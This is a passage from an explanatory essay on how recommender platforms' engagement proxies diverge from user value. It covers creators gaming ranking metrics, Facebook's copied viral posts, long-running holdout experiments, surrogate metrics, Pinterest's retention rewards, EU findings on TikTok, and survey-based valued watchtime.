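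Survey answers also depend on the question and the setting. In the Twitter audit, participants judged one tweet after another, and the researchers could not rule out that the participants got tired. The answers were also about single tweets, not the feed as a whole. A person might not want to see any particular upsetting report about a war but still want to know that the war is going on. If a platform removed every unwanted item, this person would be less informed than they wanted to be.

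A designer may also not want to serve users' reflective preferences. Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to users' own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. In the Twitter audit, stated preferences instead favoured the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, not just an impulse that reflection would correct. This result would be acceptable to a designer who wants to satisfy users' considered wishes, but not to one who wants to reduce political division.

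Users' behaviour still doesn't establish what they want. Someone who repeatedly says they stay too long on a platform may only be expressing an ideal, but this is harder to dismiss if they also set up break reminders. When users' behaviour conflicts with their answers, the platform at least has a reason to investigate, whether or not it uses those answers in its ranking.

When the platform itself has produced a preference, what users watch may match what they say they want. After months of political commentary, a former gardening fan may watch it every evening and sincerely tell a survey that this is what they want. Whether the recommender has gamed its proxy or introduced the user to a new interest depends on whether we go by the user's judgement before the change or after it. Designers who use Carroll and colleagues' method have to take a position on this, because they must decide which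 changes are safe before they can penalise the rest.

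## Creators who produce for the metric

A recommender can change the items it ranks as well as the people who use them, because creators want their work shown. Suppose a platform finds that viewers tend to cook from the recipe videos they save, so it starts ranking by saves. Some creators then notice that viewers save a video more often if the ingredients flash past too quickly to read. A few months later, such videos fill the top of the feed, and they are worse to cook from than the old ones. The platform's finding was correct for the videos it had studied, but nobody had made those videos to collect saves.

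YouTube creators changed the length of their videos to suit the watch-time metric, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. An ordinary A/B test is unlikely to detect this kind of response, because both groups of users see work by the same creators, who have little reason to react to a two-week change that affects a small part of their audience. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured only the effects on viewers.

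### Quality, tricks and the prize of a recommendation

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model the creators' response as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality, $x$, and into gaming tricks, $g$. Quality is effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Tricks, such as sensational wording, raise engagement at the user's expense. The game has four steps:

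1. All creators choose their quality and tricks at the same time.
2. A user arrives at the platform.
3. The platform sets aside any item that this user would rather leave than consume, and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement score.
4. The user consumes the recommended item, or leaves if nothing is worth consuming.

In the simplest version, engagement $M$, the user's utility $u$ and the creator's cost $c$ are

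$$M = x + g \qquad u = \alpha + x - \frac{g}{t} \qquad c = x + \gamma g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the value of an item made without any effort, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $\gamma$ is the cost of a unit of tricks compared with a unit of quality. It lies between 0 and 1, so tricks are always the cheaper way to raise engagement. A utility of zero means the item is exactly as good as whatever the user would otherwise do. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator, who pays the cost of production whether or not anyone sees the item. The expected payoff is therefore

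$$P(\text{recommended}) - c$$

For some kinds of text, $\gamma$ may be close to zero. Adding a moral-emotional word to a tweet, for example, takes almost no effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel (2021), which found that each additional word of this kind went with a 12% higher chance that people would share the tweet.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0$, $t = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, and that the platform has three videos to choose from.

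| Video | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guide | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guide with teasers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Thin clickbait | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The clickbait would get the most engagement, but the user would leave, so the platform recommends the guide with teasers instead. Its creator spent 0.5 and receives 1, for a profit of 0.5. The creator of the plain guide also spent 0.5 and loses all of it, although the user would have preferred that guide.

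The winner's choice is not stable, because a rival could add slightly more quality and tricks and take the recommendation. Creators can keep outbidding each other until the effort costs 1, the full value of a recommendation. With fixed choices, some creator can therefore always gain by changing strategy alone, so the only equilibrium is one in which creators randomise. With two creators and the numbers above, each draws a number between 0 and 0.8, with all values equally likely, and uses that amount of both quality and tricks. A draw of 0.4 wins half the time and costs 0.5, while a draw of 0.8 always wins and costs 1, so both break even on average. A creator who instead spent 0.5 on quality alone would win only 31% of the time and lose 0.19 on average.

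### Why better items contain more tricks

In the game, items with more tricks also have more quality. A creator who wants more engagement adds tricks because they take little effort, but each trick makes the user more likely to leave, so the creator also has to add just enough quality to keep the user. In the example, the amounts of tricks and quality are always equal.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together when all users have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take at least some effort to produce. If tolerance varies, the two still rise together among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

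The proof also assumes that users know how good an item is before they consume it. People who click on a misleading title usually find out afterwards. A creator who can fool users does not need to combine tricks with quality, so the link between tricks and quality could weaken or disappear.

To check the result on real posts, the researchers used data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users, a larger sample than the 806 people in the audit described earlier. Participants had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4. The researchers used this rating as a measure of tricks and likes as a measure of quality. The table shows the rank correlations between the anger ratings and likes.

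| Feed | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chronological | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All the correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently. A bigger problem is that the data, though consistent with the prediction, hardly test it. Likes are a form of engagement, and in the game both tricks and quality raise engagement. If anger itself makes people like a tweet, angry tweets will get more likes even if they are no better than calm ones. The number of likes also correlated positively with many other emotions, including pleasant ones, so the pattern may only mean that people like emotional tweets.

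### When costlier tricks lower quality

In the game, a platform that tries to improve its content by making tricks harder to use can instead make it worse. The next table keeps $\alpha = 0$, $t = 1$ and two creators, and changes only the cost of tricks.

| Cost of tricks ($\gamma$) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality consumed | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| User's utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

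This is because a recommendation is worth only 1, so no creator will spend more than that. When tricks are free, the most ambitious creators can spend all of it on quality. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they still use as many tricks as the user will tolerate, because tricks still cost less than quality, but a third of their spending now goes on tricks.

The decline depends on tricks taking less effort than quality. If $\gamma$ rose above 1, creators would put all their effort into quality, and the average in this example would jump back to 0.67. A penalty for clickbait could therefore do harm if it is small, even though a large one would work.

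Free tricks do not guarantee good content when users differ, either. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with $N$ kinds of user whose tolerance for tricks varies widely. Each creator must aim at one kind and can expect to win only a small share of the audience, so putting much into quality isn't worthwhile. Average quality is then at most $1/N$, or 0.1 with ten kinds of user, compared with two thirds if the platform ranked by quality itself.

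Based on the main result, Immorlica and colleagues encourage platforms to publish their ranking formulas. Creators then no longer have to work the formula out, so tricks take less effort and the quality of what people consume may improve. But this recommendation calls for caution, because average quality consumed is itself only a proxy for what the user gets from the platform. The last row of the table shows that the user's utility is zero however much effort tricks take, because creators match each addition to quality with tricks that cancel it out.

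### When random recommendations serve users better

Suppose that even an effortless item, such as a friend's unedited holiday video, is worth something to the user. In the table, $\alpha = 1$, and there are again two creators and a tolerance of 1. The table compares ranking by engagement with choosing at random among the items the user would be willing to consume, and with an ideal system that ranks by quality alone. All figures are averages for the recommended item.

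| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

With random recommendations, effort does not affect a creator's chance of being shown, so creators put no effort into quality or tricks. The user gets an item made without effort, which has a utility of 1. If the platform ranks by engagement and tricks take no effort, creators keep adding tricks until the user is about to leave, so the user gains nothing even though the items are of much higher quality.

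Raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality by about four fifths but makes the user slightly better off, because some creators no longer use as many tricks as the user will tolerate. In this case, publishing the ranking formula would raise quality but lower the user's utility.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking does worse than random recommendation whenever $\alpha$ is positive and all users have the same tolerance. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, utility is zero under both. In a variant based on watch time, with two kinds of user, engagement ranking could beat random recommendation if their tolerances were fairly close, but could lose if they were far apart. The game also assumes that creators only care about being recommended. Many real creators want to do good work or keep a reputation, so a random feed would probably contain better content than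 the model implies, and an engagement-based feed might contain fewer tricks.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. Choosing the most engaging item from a fixed set maximizes engagement by definition, but Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with many kinds of user in which creators invest so little that ranking by quality would have produced more engagement. This cannot happen when all users are identical. To rank by quality, a platform would need to estimate it, and the researchers suggest using occasional user feedback.

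### Copied posts on Facebook

In the game, a more engaging item takes more effort to make. On Facebook, some page owners avoided most of that effort by copying. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Jeff Allen, then a Facebook employee, of popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. People outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of these pages and groups. Their main tactic was reposting content that had already attracted a lot of engagement elsewhere.

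According to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021), which discusses a leaked report by Allen, the foreign-run pages included the largest Christian American page on Facebook. The pages' owners did not need to understand American culture, because they could tell from other people's likes and shares which posts had already worked.

Advertising money gave creators a reason to produce for the metric on a large scale. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) reports that an owner of several Facebook pages could get up to twice as many people to click on an article, and bring in advertising money, by posting it on all of them. Facebook's design did not penalise this duplication enough, and clickbait farms around the world exploited that weakness.

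A stolen joke can be just as funny as the original, so copying does not necessarily make a post worse for its reader. But it harms the people who did the work, who have to share their audience with the pages that copied it. It also misleads readers about who is addressing them, which matters more when a page claims to speak for a religious or ethnic community.

Facebook's internal analyses showed that engagement and quality could diverge. In 2019, one found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring system. A year later, another found that users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, as worse for the world than average.

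Cunningham and colleagues warn that selection can distort such comparisons. If a feed ranks by both engagement and quality, a low-quality post appears only when its predicted engagement is high. Among the posts people see, engagement and quality will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated across all posts. Participants in their workshop nevertheless thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict. Such a conflict would be consistent with the game, in which quality and engagement rise together, because the game treats tricks as separate from quality, while a platform's quality score may include a penalty for them.

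### Facebook's most-viewed posts

Since 2021, Facebook has published quarterly lists of the 20 posts and 20 links that the most people in the United States saw in their feeds. Allen (2022), in *The Integrity Institute’s Analysis of Facebook’s Widely Viewed Content Report*, put each of these through four checks. An item failed if any of the following applied:

- **Anonymity.** A typical user could not find the name of a real person responsible for it.
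- **Copying.** Earlier copies existed, and the account mainly reposted other people's material.
- **Spamming.** A network of pages or groups was sharing nearly identical material.
- **Rule-breaking.** The item, or the account behind it, had violated Facebook's rules.

The share that failed rose from 65% to 85% during 2021. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 60% to 80% for 2021 and 2022. Unoriginal posts made up most of the top content in every quarter Allen examined, and many of them reused jokes or questions that had already gone viral on other sites.

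Part of the increase came from Facebook rather than from creators. Earlier in 2021, Facebook had deliberately promoted health information from organisations such as UNICEF, and these posts passed the checks easily. By the last quarter, short videos from Instagram, many from anonymous accounts, had replaced them on the lists. The share of anonymous items rose from 5% to 45%, largely because Facebook had changed what it promoted.

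In the second quarter of 2022, 7 of the top 40 items (17.5%) broke Facebook's rules, according to Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022*. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* stated that none of the top content did so in the following quarter, and the company was cautiously optimistic about its progress. But Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* found little change in the number of posts that failed his checks. Meta had measured compliance with its rules, all of which a copied post from an anonymous page can meet. One of the 20 top links showed most visitors a short article without adverts but sent people arriving from Facebook elsewhere, a technique known as cloaking. Allen considered this a likely violation that Meta had missed.

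The checks are also a proxy. They record where a post came from and how it spread, not whether people valued it, and an anonymous page can post something useful. The lists also cover very little of what people see. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts the top 20 posts at about 0.03% of views in the US feed in the second quarter of 2026, although the most popular one reached 38.9 million accounts. Allen points out that a list of top posts is not a representative sample. He uses it to find out what the platform rewards most, and the extreme cases are informative for that purpose because other creators can see them and copy what worked.

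Allen also tested a possible remedy, a version of PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on. It gives a page or account a high score if others with high scores link to it. Among the items in the lists, 87% of those with scores from 0 to 2 failed the checks, while 93% of those with scores of 3 or more passed. The scores separated the two groups well, but Allen measured this on accounts that had nothing to gain from a high score. If Facebook started ranking by it, the owner of a network of pages would have a reason to collect links from better-connected accounts, and a high score might soon become weaker evidence of original work.

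## Detecting distortion with long-running experiments

Clickbait raises clicks on the day it appears, but people who feel cheated by it may not start visiting less often until months later. A typical A/B test ends after one or two weeks, so it measures the whole gain in clicks but very little of the loss in visits.

Suppose a change to a feed makes every active user view 1% more posts from the first day. It also makes the feed slightly more tiresome, so each week an extra 0.05% of the remaining users stop coming back. The table compares the old and new feeds using these invented figures.

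| Time since the change | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views per active user | +1% | +1% | +1% | +1% |
| Active users | −0.1% | −1.0% | −2.6% | −5.1% |
| Total views | **+0.9%** | 0% | −1.6% | **−4.1%** |

After two weeks, the team sees a clear gain and launches the change. Some users have already left because of it, but they may be too few to distinguish from chance differences between the groups. Views per active user also don't show the loss. They stay 1% higher indefinitely, because people who leave drop out of the calculation. To find the loss, the analyst has to count everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who no longer visit.

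A holdout experiment gives the loss time to appear. The company keeps a random group of users on an older or different system for months or years and compares them with everyone else. Because the group is random, a lasting difference in activity is probably caused by the system rather than by differences between the users.

### Quality terms at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook ran a holdout experiment on its quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that reflect a post's quality instead of its predicted engagement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. The largest effects came from switching off the terms against clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to show adverts). After one month, the group was more active than other users on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it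 was less active.

So the quality terms reduced activity on Facebook at first and increased it later. A team that judged them by impressions after a month would have rejected them. But the evidence has gaps. The one-month figure comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say how much activity later declined without the terms. The experiment also removed several terms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

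YouTube noticed in 2015 that sensationalist tabloid videos were appearing on its home page, and it began to demote them. Cristos Goodrow has described the effect on watch time twice, in a book by the investor John Doerr (the account Cunningham and colleagues cite) and in YouTube's 2021 post on recommendations.

| | Doerr's book | Goodrow's 2021 post |
|---|---|---|
| Early effect on watch time | −0.5% after three weeks | Not mentioned |
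| Later effect on watch time | Recovered and then rose, by three months | +0.5% over two and a half months |
| Compared with | A holdout group | YouTube without any limits on such videos |

The two accounts are compatible if they describe the same change, since watch time could have been 0.5% lower after three weeks and 0.5% higher about two months later. The same figure appearing with opposite signs may be a coincidence, or one account may have the figure wrong. Goodrow is the source of both, so neither independently confirms the other. The important difference is the early dip. According to the book, a three-week test would have counted against demoting these videos, whereas the 2021 post, read alone, gives the impression that demoting them simply raised watch time.

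Cunningham and colleagues also cite the 2021 post as evidence that YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 increased retention in the long term. The post reports the 20% drop in views but does not mention retention, so it is weak support for that claim.

### What users lose with a chronological feed

Long experiments have also produced evidence for engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues collect results from several tests in which users received a largely chronological feed.

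| Platform and start of test | When measured | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | After 10 days | Time spent −3%, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Average over 3 months | Time spent −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Average over 3 months | Time spent −10% |
| Twitter, 2016 | Reported in 2022 | About 38% fewer impressions a day |

Facebook's ten-day result is small compared with its three-month result. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but the continuing decline in the shorter one suggests that a quick test can understate the benefits of engagement ranking, just as it can understate those of quality terms.

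Time spent and impressions are close to what these rankings optimise, so the losses in the table don't prove that users got less value. Better evidence comes from the workshop's reports that users on such feeds also came back less often. Opening the app again takes more of a decision than continuing to scroll. Predicted engagement therefore seems to carry some information about value.

These tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from predicted engagement, because the normal feeds also used many other terms, including quality terms. The chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Even so, in the 2020 experiments they increased the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, the chronological group saw "marginally abusive" posts at about an 8% higher rate. A company could therefore gain from using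 engagement predictions and still lose users if it relied on them alone.

Long holdouts are slow and can withhold something useful from the people in them. Facebook's experiment left some users with weaker protection from clickbait for two years. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* describes a much more serious case. New York's attorney general alleges that in early 2022, TikTok withheld a protection against repetitive distressing videos from about 10% of its US users, an estimated 15 million people. One was a 16-year-old who later died by suicide. According to the article, an internal review linked the repetitive harmful videos he had seen to TikTok's decision to withhold the protection from his account.

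### When a quick metric can replace a slow one

A surrogate metric is a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one. Medical researchers, for example, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. A platform could use the number of users who save an item within two weeks as a surrogate for the number still active after six months.

Let $Z$ be the version of the feed a user gets, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the long-run outcome. The surrogate is valid for a given change if

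$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Once the analyst knows a user's value of $S$, knowing which feed the user had must not improve the prediction of $Y$. Medical statisticians call this the Prentice criterion. To forecast from older data, the analyst also needs the relationship between $S$ and $Y$ in that data to hold during the new experiment. The expected outcome under the new feed is then

$$E[Y \mid Z=\text{new}] = \sum_s P(S=s \mid Z=\text{new})\, E[Y \mid S=s]$$

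The condition can fail even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. Suppose that in older data, 60% of users who saved something were active six months later, compared with 40% of the others. With the old feed, 20% of users save something, so 44% of all users stay active. A new version raises the share of savers to 30%, and the formula gives a forecast of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. The table shows three hypothetical ways the new version might have raised saves.

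| Version | Share who save | Savers still active | Others still active | All users still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |
| Better items | 30% | 60% | 40% | **46%** |
| Save button that people press by accident | 30% | 53% | 40% | 44% |
| Annoying pop-up that asks people to save | 30% | 50% | 37% | 41% |

The forecast is right only for the better items. The accidental button adds savers who are no more likely to stay than people who save nothing, so it raises the surrogate without changing the outcome. The pop-up adds the same kind of savers and also drives people away. Both are examples of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. After two weeks, the new versions all have the same number of savers, so the surrogate can't distinguish them. Creators can also break the condition, for instance by flashing a recipe's ingredients too quickly to read.

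### Learning from past experiments

A company can check a surrogate against earlier changes whose long-run effects it already knows. It treats each past experiment as one data point and looks for weights that convert short-term effects into long-term ones:

$$\Delta Y_k \approx \sum_j \beta_j \, \Delta S_{jk}$$

Here $\Delta S_{jk}$ is the early effect of experiment $k$ on metric $j$, $\Delta Y_k$ is its long-run effect, and $\beta_j$ is the weight for that metric. The results in the next table are invented and follow an exact rule, but real results would be scattered around it.

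| Past change | Clicks after 2 weeks | Saves after 2 weeks | Active users after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder headlines | +3% | 0% | −0.3% |
| More notifications | +2% | 0% | −0.2% |
| Better search | +1% | +2% | +0.5% |
| Fewer repeated items | 0% | +1% | +0.3% |

The weights are −0.1 for clicks and +0.3 for saves. A new change that raises clicks by 4% and saves by 1% has a forecast effect of −0.4% + 0.3% = −0.1%, so the company should be wary of it even though both early metrics rose.

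A comparison of individual users might have given clicks a positive weight, because keen users click more and also stay longer. Comparing experiments avoids this problem because each experiment assigned users at random. But a test group can still contain more keen users by chance, which makes its early and late metrics both look good and creates a false relationship between them. To prevent this, the analyst can measure the early effect on one half of each experiment's users and the late effect on the other half.

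The method also needs many experiments that ran long enough, and it may fail for a new kind of change. For example, weights learned from headline and search experiments are of little use for judging autoplay.

Workshop participants also thought that engagement requiring more effort or showing clearer intent tends to matter more for retention, such as writing a long comment instead of a short one, or following a creator.

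### Clicks and saves on Pinterest

Work at Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images, gives this expectation some support. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) screened possible proxies for retention. They looked for metrics that correlate with later visits, can be observed during or soon after a session, and still predict them when the analysis includes related metrics.

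They began with users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They used these users' behaviour on a single day to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. The predictions were moderately accurate. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time.

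Wang and colleagues compared two ways of expressing each behaviour. One was its percentile in the user's own history. The other controlled for impressions by dividing the number of actions $a$ by the number of Pins seen $I$, then subtracting the user's typical rate over the previous two weeks:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{a}{I} - \text{median}\left(\frac{a}{I}\right)$$

Suppose a user normally sees 20 Pins and clicks on 2 of them. One day, the user sees 100 and clicks on 6. The number of clicks is unusually high, but the rate has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, so $\hat{x}$ is −0.04.

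| Behaviour | Association with later activity, by percentile | Association after controlling for impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Light engagement with many kinds of content | Positive | Negative |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |
| Deep engagement with many kinds of content | Positive | Positive |
| Moving from one Pin to related Pins | Positive | Positive |

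Wang and colleagues conclude that the shallow behaviours mainly reflect broad but superficial browsing. The change of sign could also be partly a product of the formula. If people who browse a lot on one day are more likely to return, dividing by impressions makes every behaviour's association with returning less positive. Good recommendations may also lead people to browse more, in which case controlling for browsing removes part of what the company wants to measure. The association between saves and returning stayed positive despite this, which makes saves the safer choice, but the analysis doesn't show that causing someone to save a Pin makes them return.

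Pinterest then tested rewards based on these findings. One of them gives a recommendation credit for useful actions later in the same session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the action at step $i$, and $\gamma$ reduces the credit for later steps. If a save is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, saves at the first and third steps give a total reward of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. With a reward for downloads and screenshots, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. The home-feed tests ran for three to four weeks, so they are only early evidence of long-term retention.

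Pinterest tested another reward that penalised Pins a user was likely to open and close within one second without doing anything useful afterwards. Home feed metrics improved overall at first, but extended measurement showed retention and engagement falling among the users Pinterest calls non-core. The change also took engagement away from other parts of the app. For non-core users, the chance of a useful action rose sharply at about half a second instead of one, so the penalty had treated some of their worthwhile views as failures.

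Pinterest cut the threshold to half a second for these users and adjusted the strength of the penalty. In a month-long test, meaningful sessions then rose by 0.16%, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. This case shows that a proxy that suits most users can still drive others away, and that an average taken early in a test can hide this effect.

### Optimising for retention directly

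A company can also try to target the people most likely to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes doing this on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese platform where recruiters contact job seekers. The existing system ranked job seekers by the probability of a match, which gave the most exposure to those already doing well. Job seekers with few matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to people who already had several.

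The new system raised the scores of users who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, as long as a match seemed reasonably likely. The increase was smaller for users who already appeared near the top of many recruiters' lists. Ute and colleagues tested the system from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters and over 20,000 job seekers in each group.

The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower in the test group, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.957, p = 0.128). This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.01, which includes both a useful reduction and a slight increase. If the true effect equals the estimate, the experiment would have needed more than three times as many users for an 80% chance of detecting it.

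Any effect was hard to detect partly because the experiment randomly assigned recruiters, not job seekers. About 70% of the job seekers in each group were also shown to recruiters in the other group, which would tend to hide any difference. The estimates were more favourable for people who had previously received few or no messages, as the designers intended, but these were not significant either. Receiving few messages may also not cause people to leave. Some people may receive few messages because they have stopped updating their profiles, and they may leave whatever the recommender does.

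### Returning out of compulsion

Retention can also mislead as a measure of value. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, returning to an app is a sign of value because the user's reflective self decides whether to open it. But the platform also records a visit when someone opens the app out of habit or wakes at two in the morning to check it.

Regulators now treat frequent visits, which a growth team might count as a success, as a possible warning sign. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) alleges that TikTok violated the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among TikTok's addictive features. The Commission says TikTok disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how often users open the app and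 how much time minors spend on it at night.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The company has also disputed related evidence from US lawsuits. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app’s effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) describes an internal document stating that features of the app gave young people a constant urge to open it. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted misleading passages and took outdated documents out of context.

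Evidence about time limits is hard to interpret. NPR's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reports that in TikTok's tests, a tool that prompted users after 60 minutes reduced daily use only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break has little effect on people who still want to watch, so this result could mean that most users were content to stay. The Commission offers another explanation, that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss. People who close a prompt without thinking have little chance to reflect on whether they want to keep watching.

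On 6 November, the European Commission made further preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of content leads the algorithm to recommend more of it. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the videos repeatedly concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

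According to Society for Computers &amp; Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want. TikTok rejected these findings too. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes a spokesperson calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate".

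Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition. If so, scoring the quality of each video separately could miss the problem. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which also makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. TikTok can still challenge the evidence before the Commission reaches a final decision.

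A holdout experiment could help settle the dispute, but only if it measured more than activity. If a less repetitive feed reduced visits, the company would need to know whether people slept better or felt relieved to use the app less. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ranking changes seldom affect wellbeing or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that a change is harmless.

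Whether the behavior Pinterest rewards is good for people depends on the user and the content. Wang and colleagues also use the term "rabbit hole", for the path from one Pin to related ones, but they treat it as a good sign and reward recommendations that lead people into it. Someone planning a kitchen may be glad to follow such a path every evening for a month, but a teenager watching weight-loss videos could produce the same record of long sessions and quick returns.

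## Correcting the objective with surveys and models of value

A person planning a kitchen and a teenager watching weight-loss videos may leave similar records of activity, but they might answer differently if the platform asked whether a video had been worth their time. Asking about every video would annoy users, so platforms ask about a small sample and use a model to estimate the other answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used surveys this way.

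### From a survey answer to a ranking score

The correction has four steps:

1. Show users a question about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?", on a small random sample of impressions.
2. Train a model to predict the answers from information about the item, the user and engagement.
3. Add the predicted answer to the value function, with its own weight.
4. Compare the predictions with answers that the model did not see in training.

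The survey sample is random because a small minority of users often produces most of the likes and comments, so engagement data mainly reflect that minority. A survey question can also clarify why someone liked a post. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a person who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

With the survey term, the value function becomes

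$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,i) + w_s\,\hat{S}(u,i)$$

where $\hat{S}(u,i)$ is the predicted answer of user $u$ about item $i$, and $w_s$ is its weight. Take the holiday photo, the provocative post and the bicycle repair guide from the first section, with weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the model also predicts the probability that the user would call each post worth their time.

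| Post | Engagement score | Predicted "worth my time" | Total, $w_s = 0.5$ | Total, $w_s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.185 | 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.685 |
| Provocation | **0.550** | 0.3 | **0.700** | 0.850 |
| Repair guide | 0.088 | 0.8 | 0.488 | **0.888** |

The repair guide moves from last place to first only if the survey's weight is above about 0.93. The survey doesn't determine that weight, so the company still has to choose it by judgement or experiment.

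### Valued watchtime

YouTube uses surveys to decide which minutes of viewing count. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then asks those who gave a very low or very high rating to explain it. YouTube counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five stars. A model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the videos they watched, and YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to monitor the model's accuracy. The company also weights other signals differently for each person. If someone shares even the videos they rate one or two stars, their shares count for little.

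Suppose that satisfied viewers of the kettle videos give four or five stars, and that they watch the teaser for an average of 2 minutes, the clear guide for 3 and the rambling guide for 8.

| Video | Total watch time | Valued watchtime | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser | 80 min | 40 min | 20 |
| Clear guide | 147 min | 144 min | **48** |
| Rambling guide | **300 min** | **192 min** | 24 |

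Valued watchtime halves the teaser's total and hardly affects the clear guide's. The rambling guide still leads, though by less, because each of its satisfied viewers needed 8 minutes to learn what the clear guide explains in 3. The measure excludes the minutes of dissatisfied viewers, but it still rewards a video for taking longer to satisfy the others. YouTube may correct for this elsewhere. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company declined to explain how it uses its metrics to rank videos.

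Some evidence suggests that adding survey predictions to a ranking improves more than the survey answers themselves. In 2020, Facebook began ranking political content partly by how it predicted users would answer its "worth your time" question. Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although the question did not mention misinformation. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

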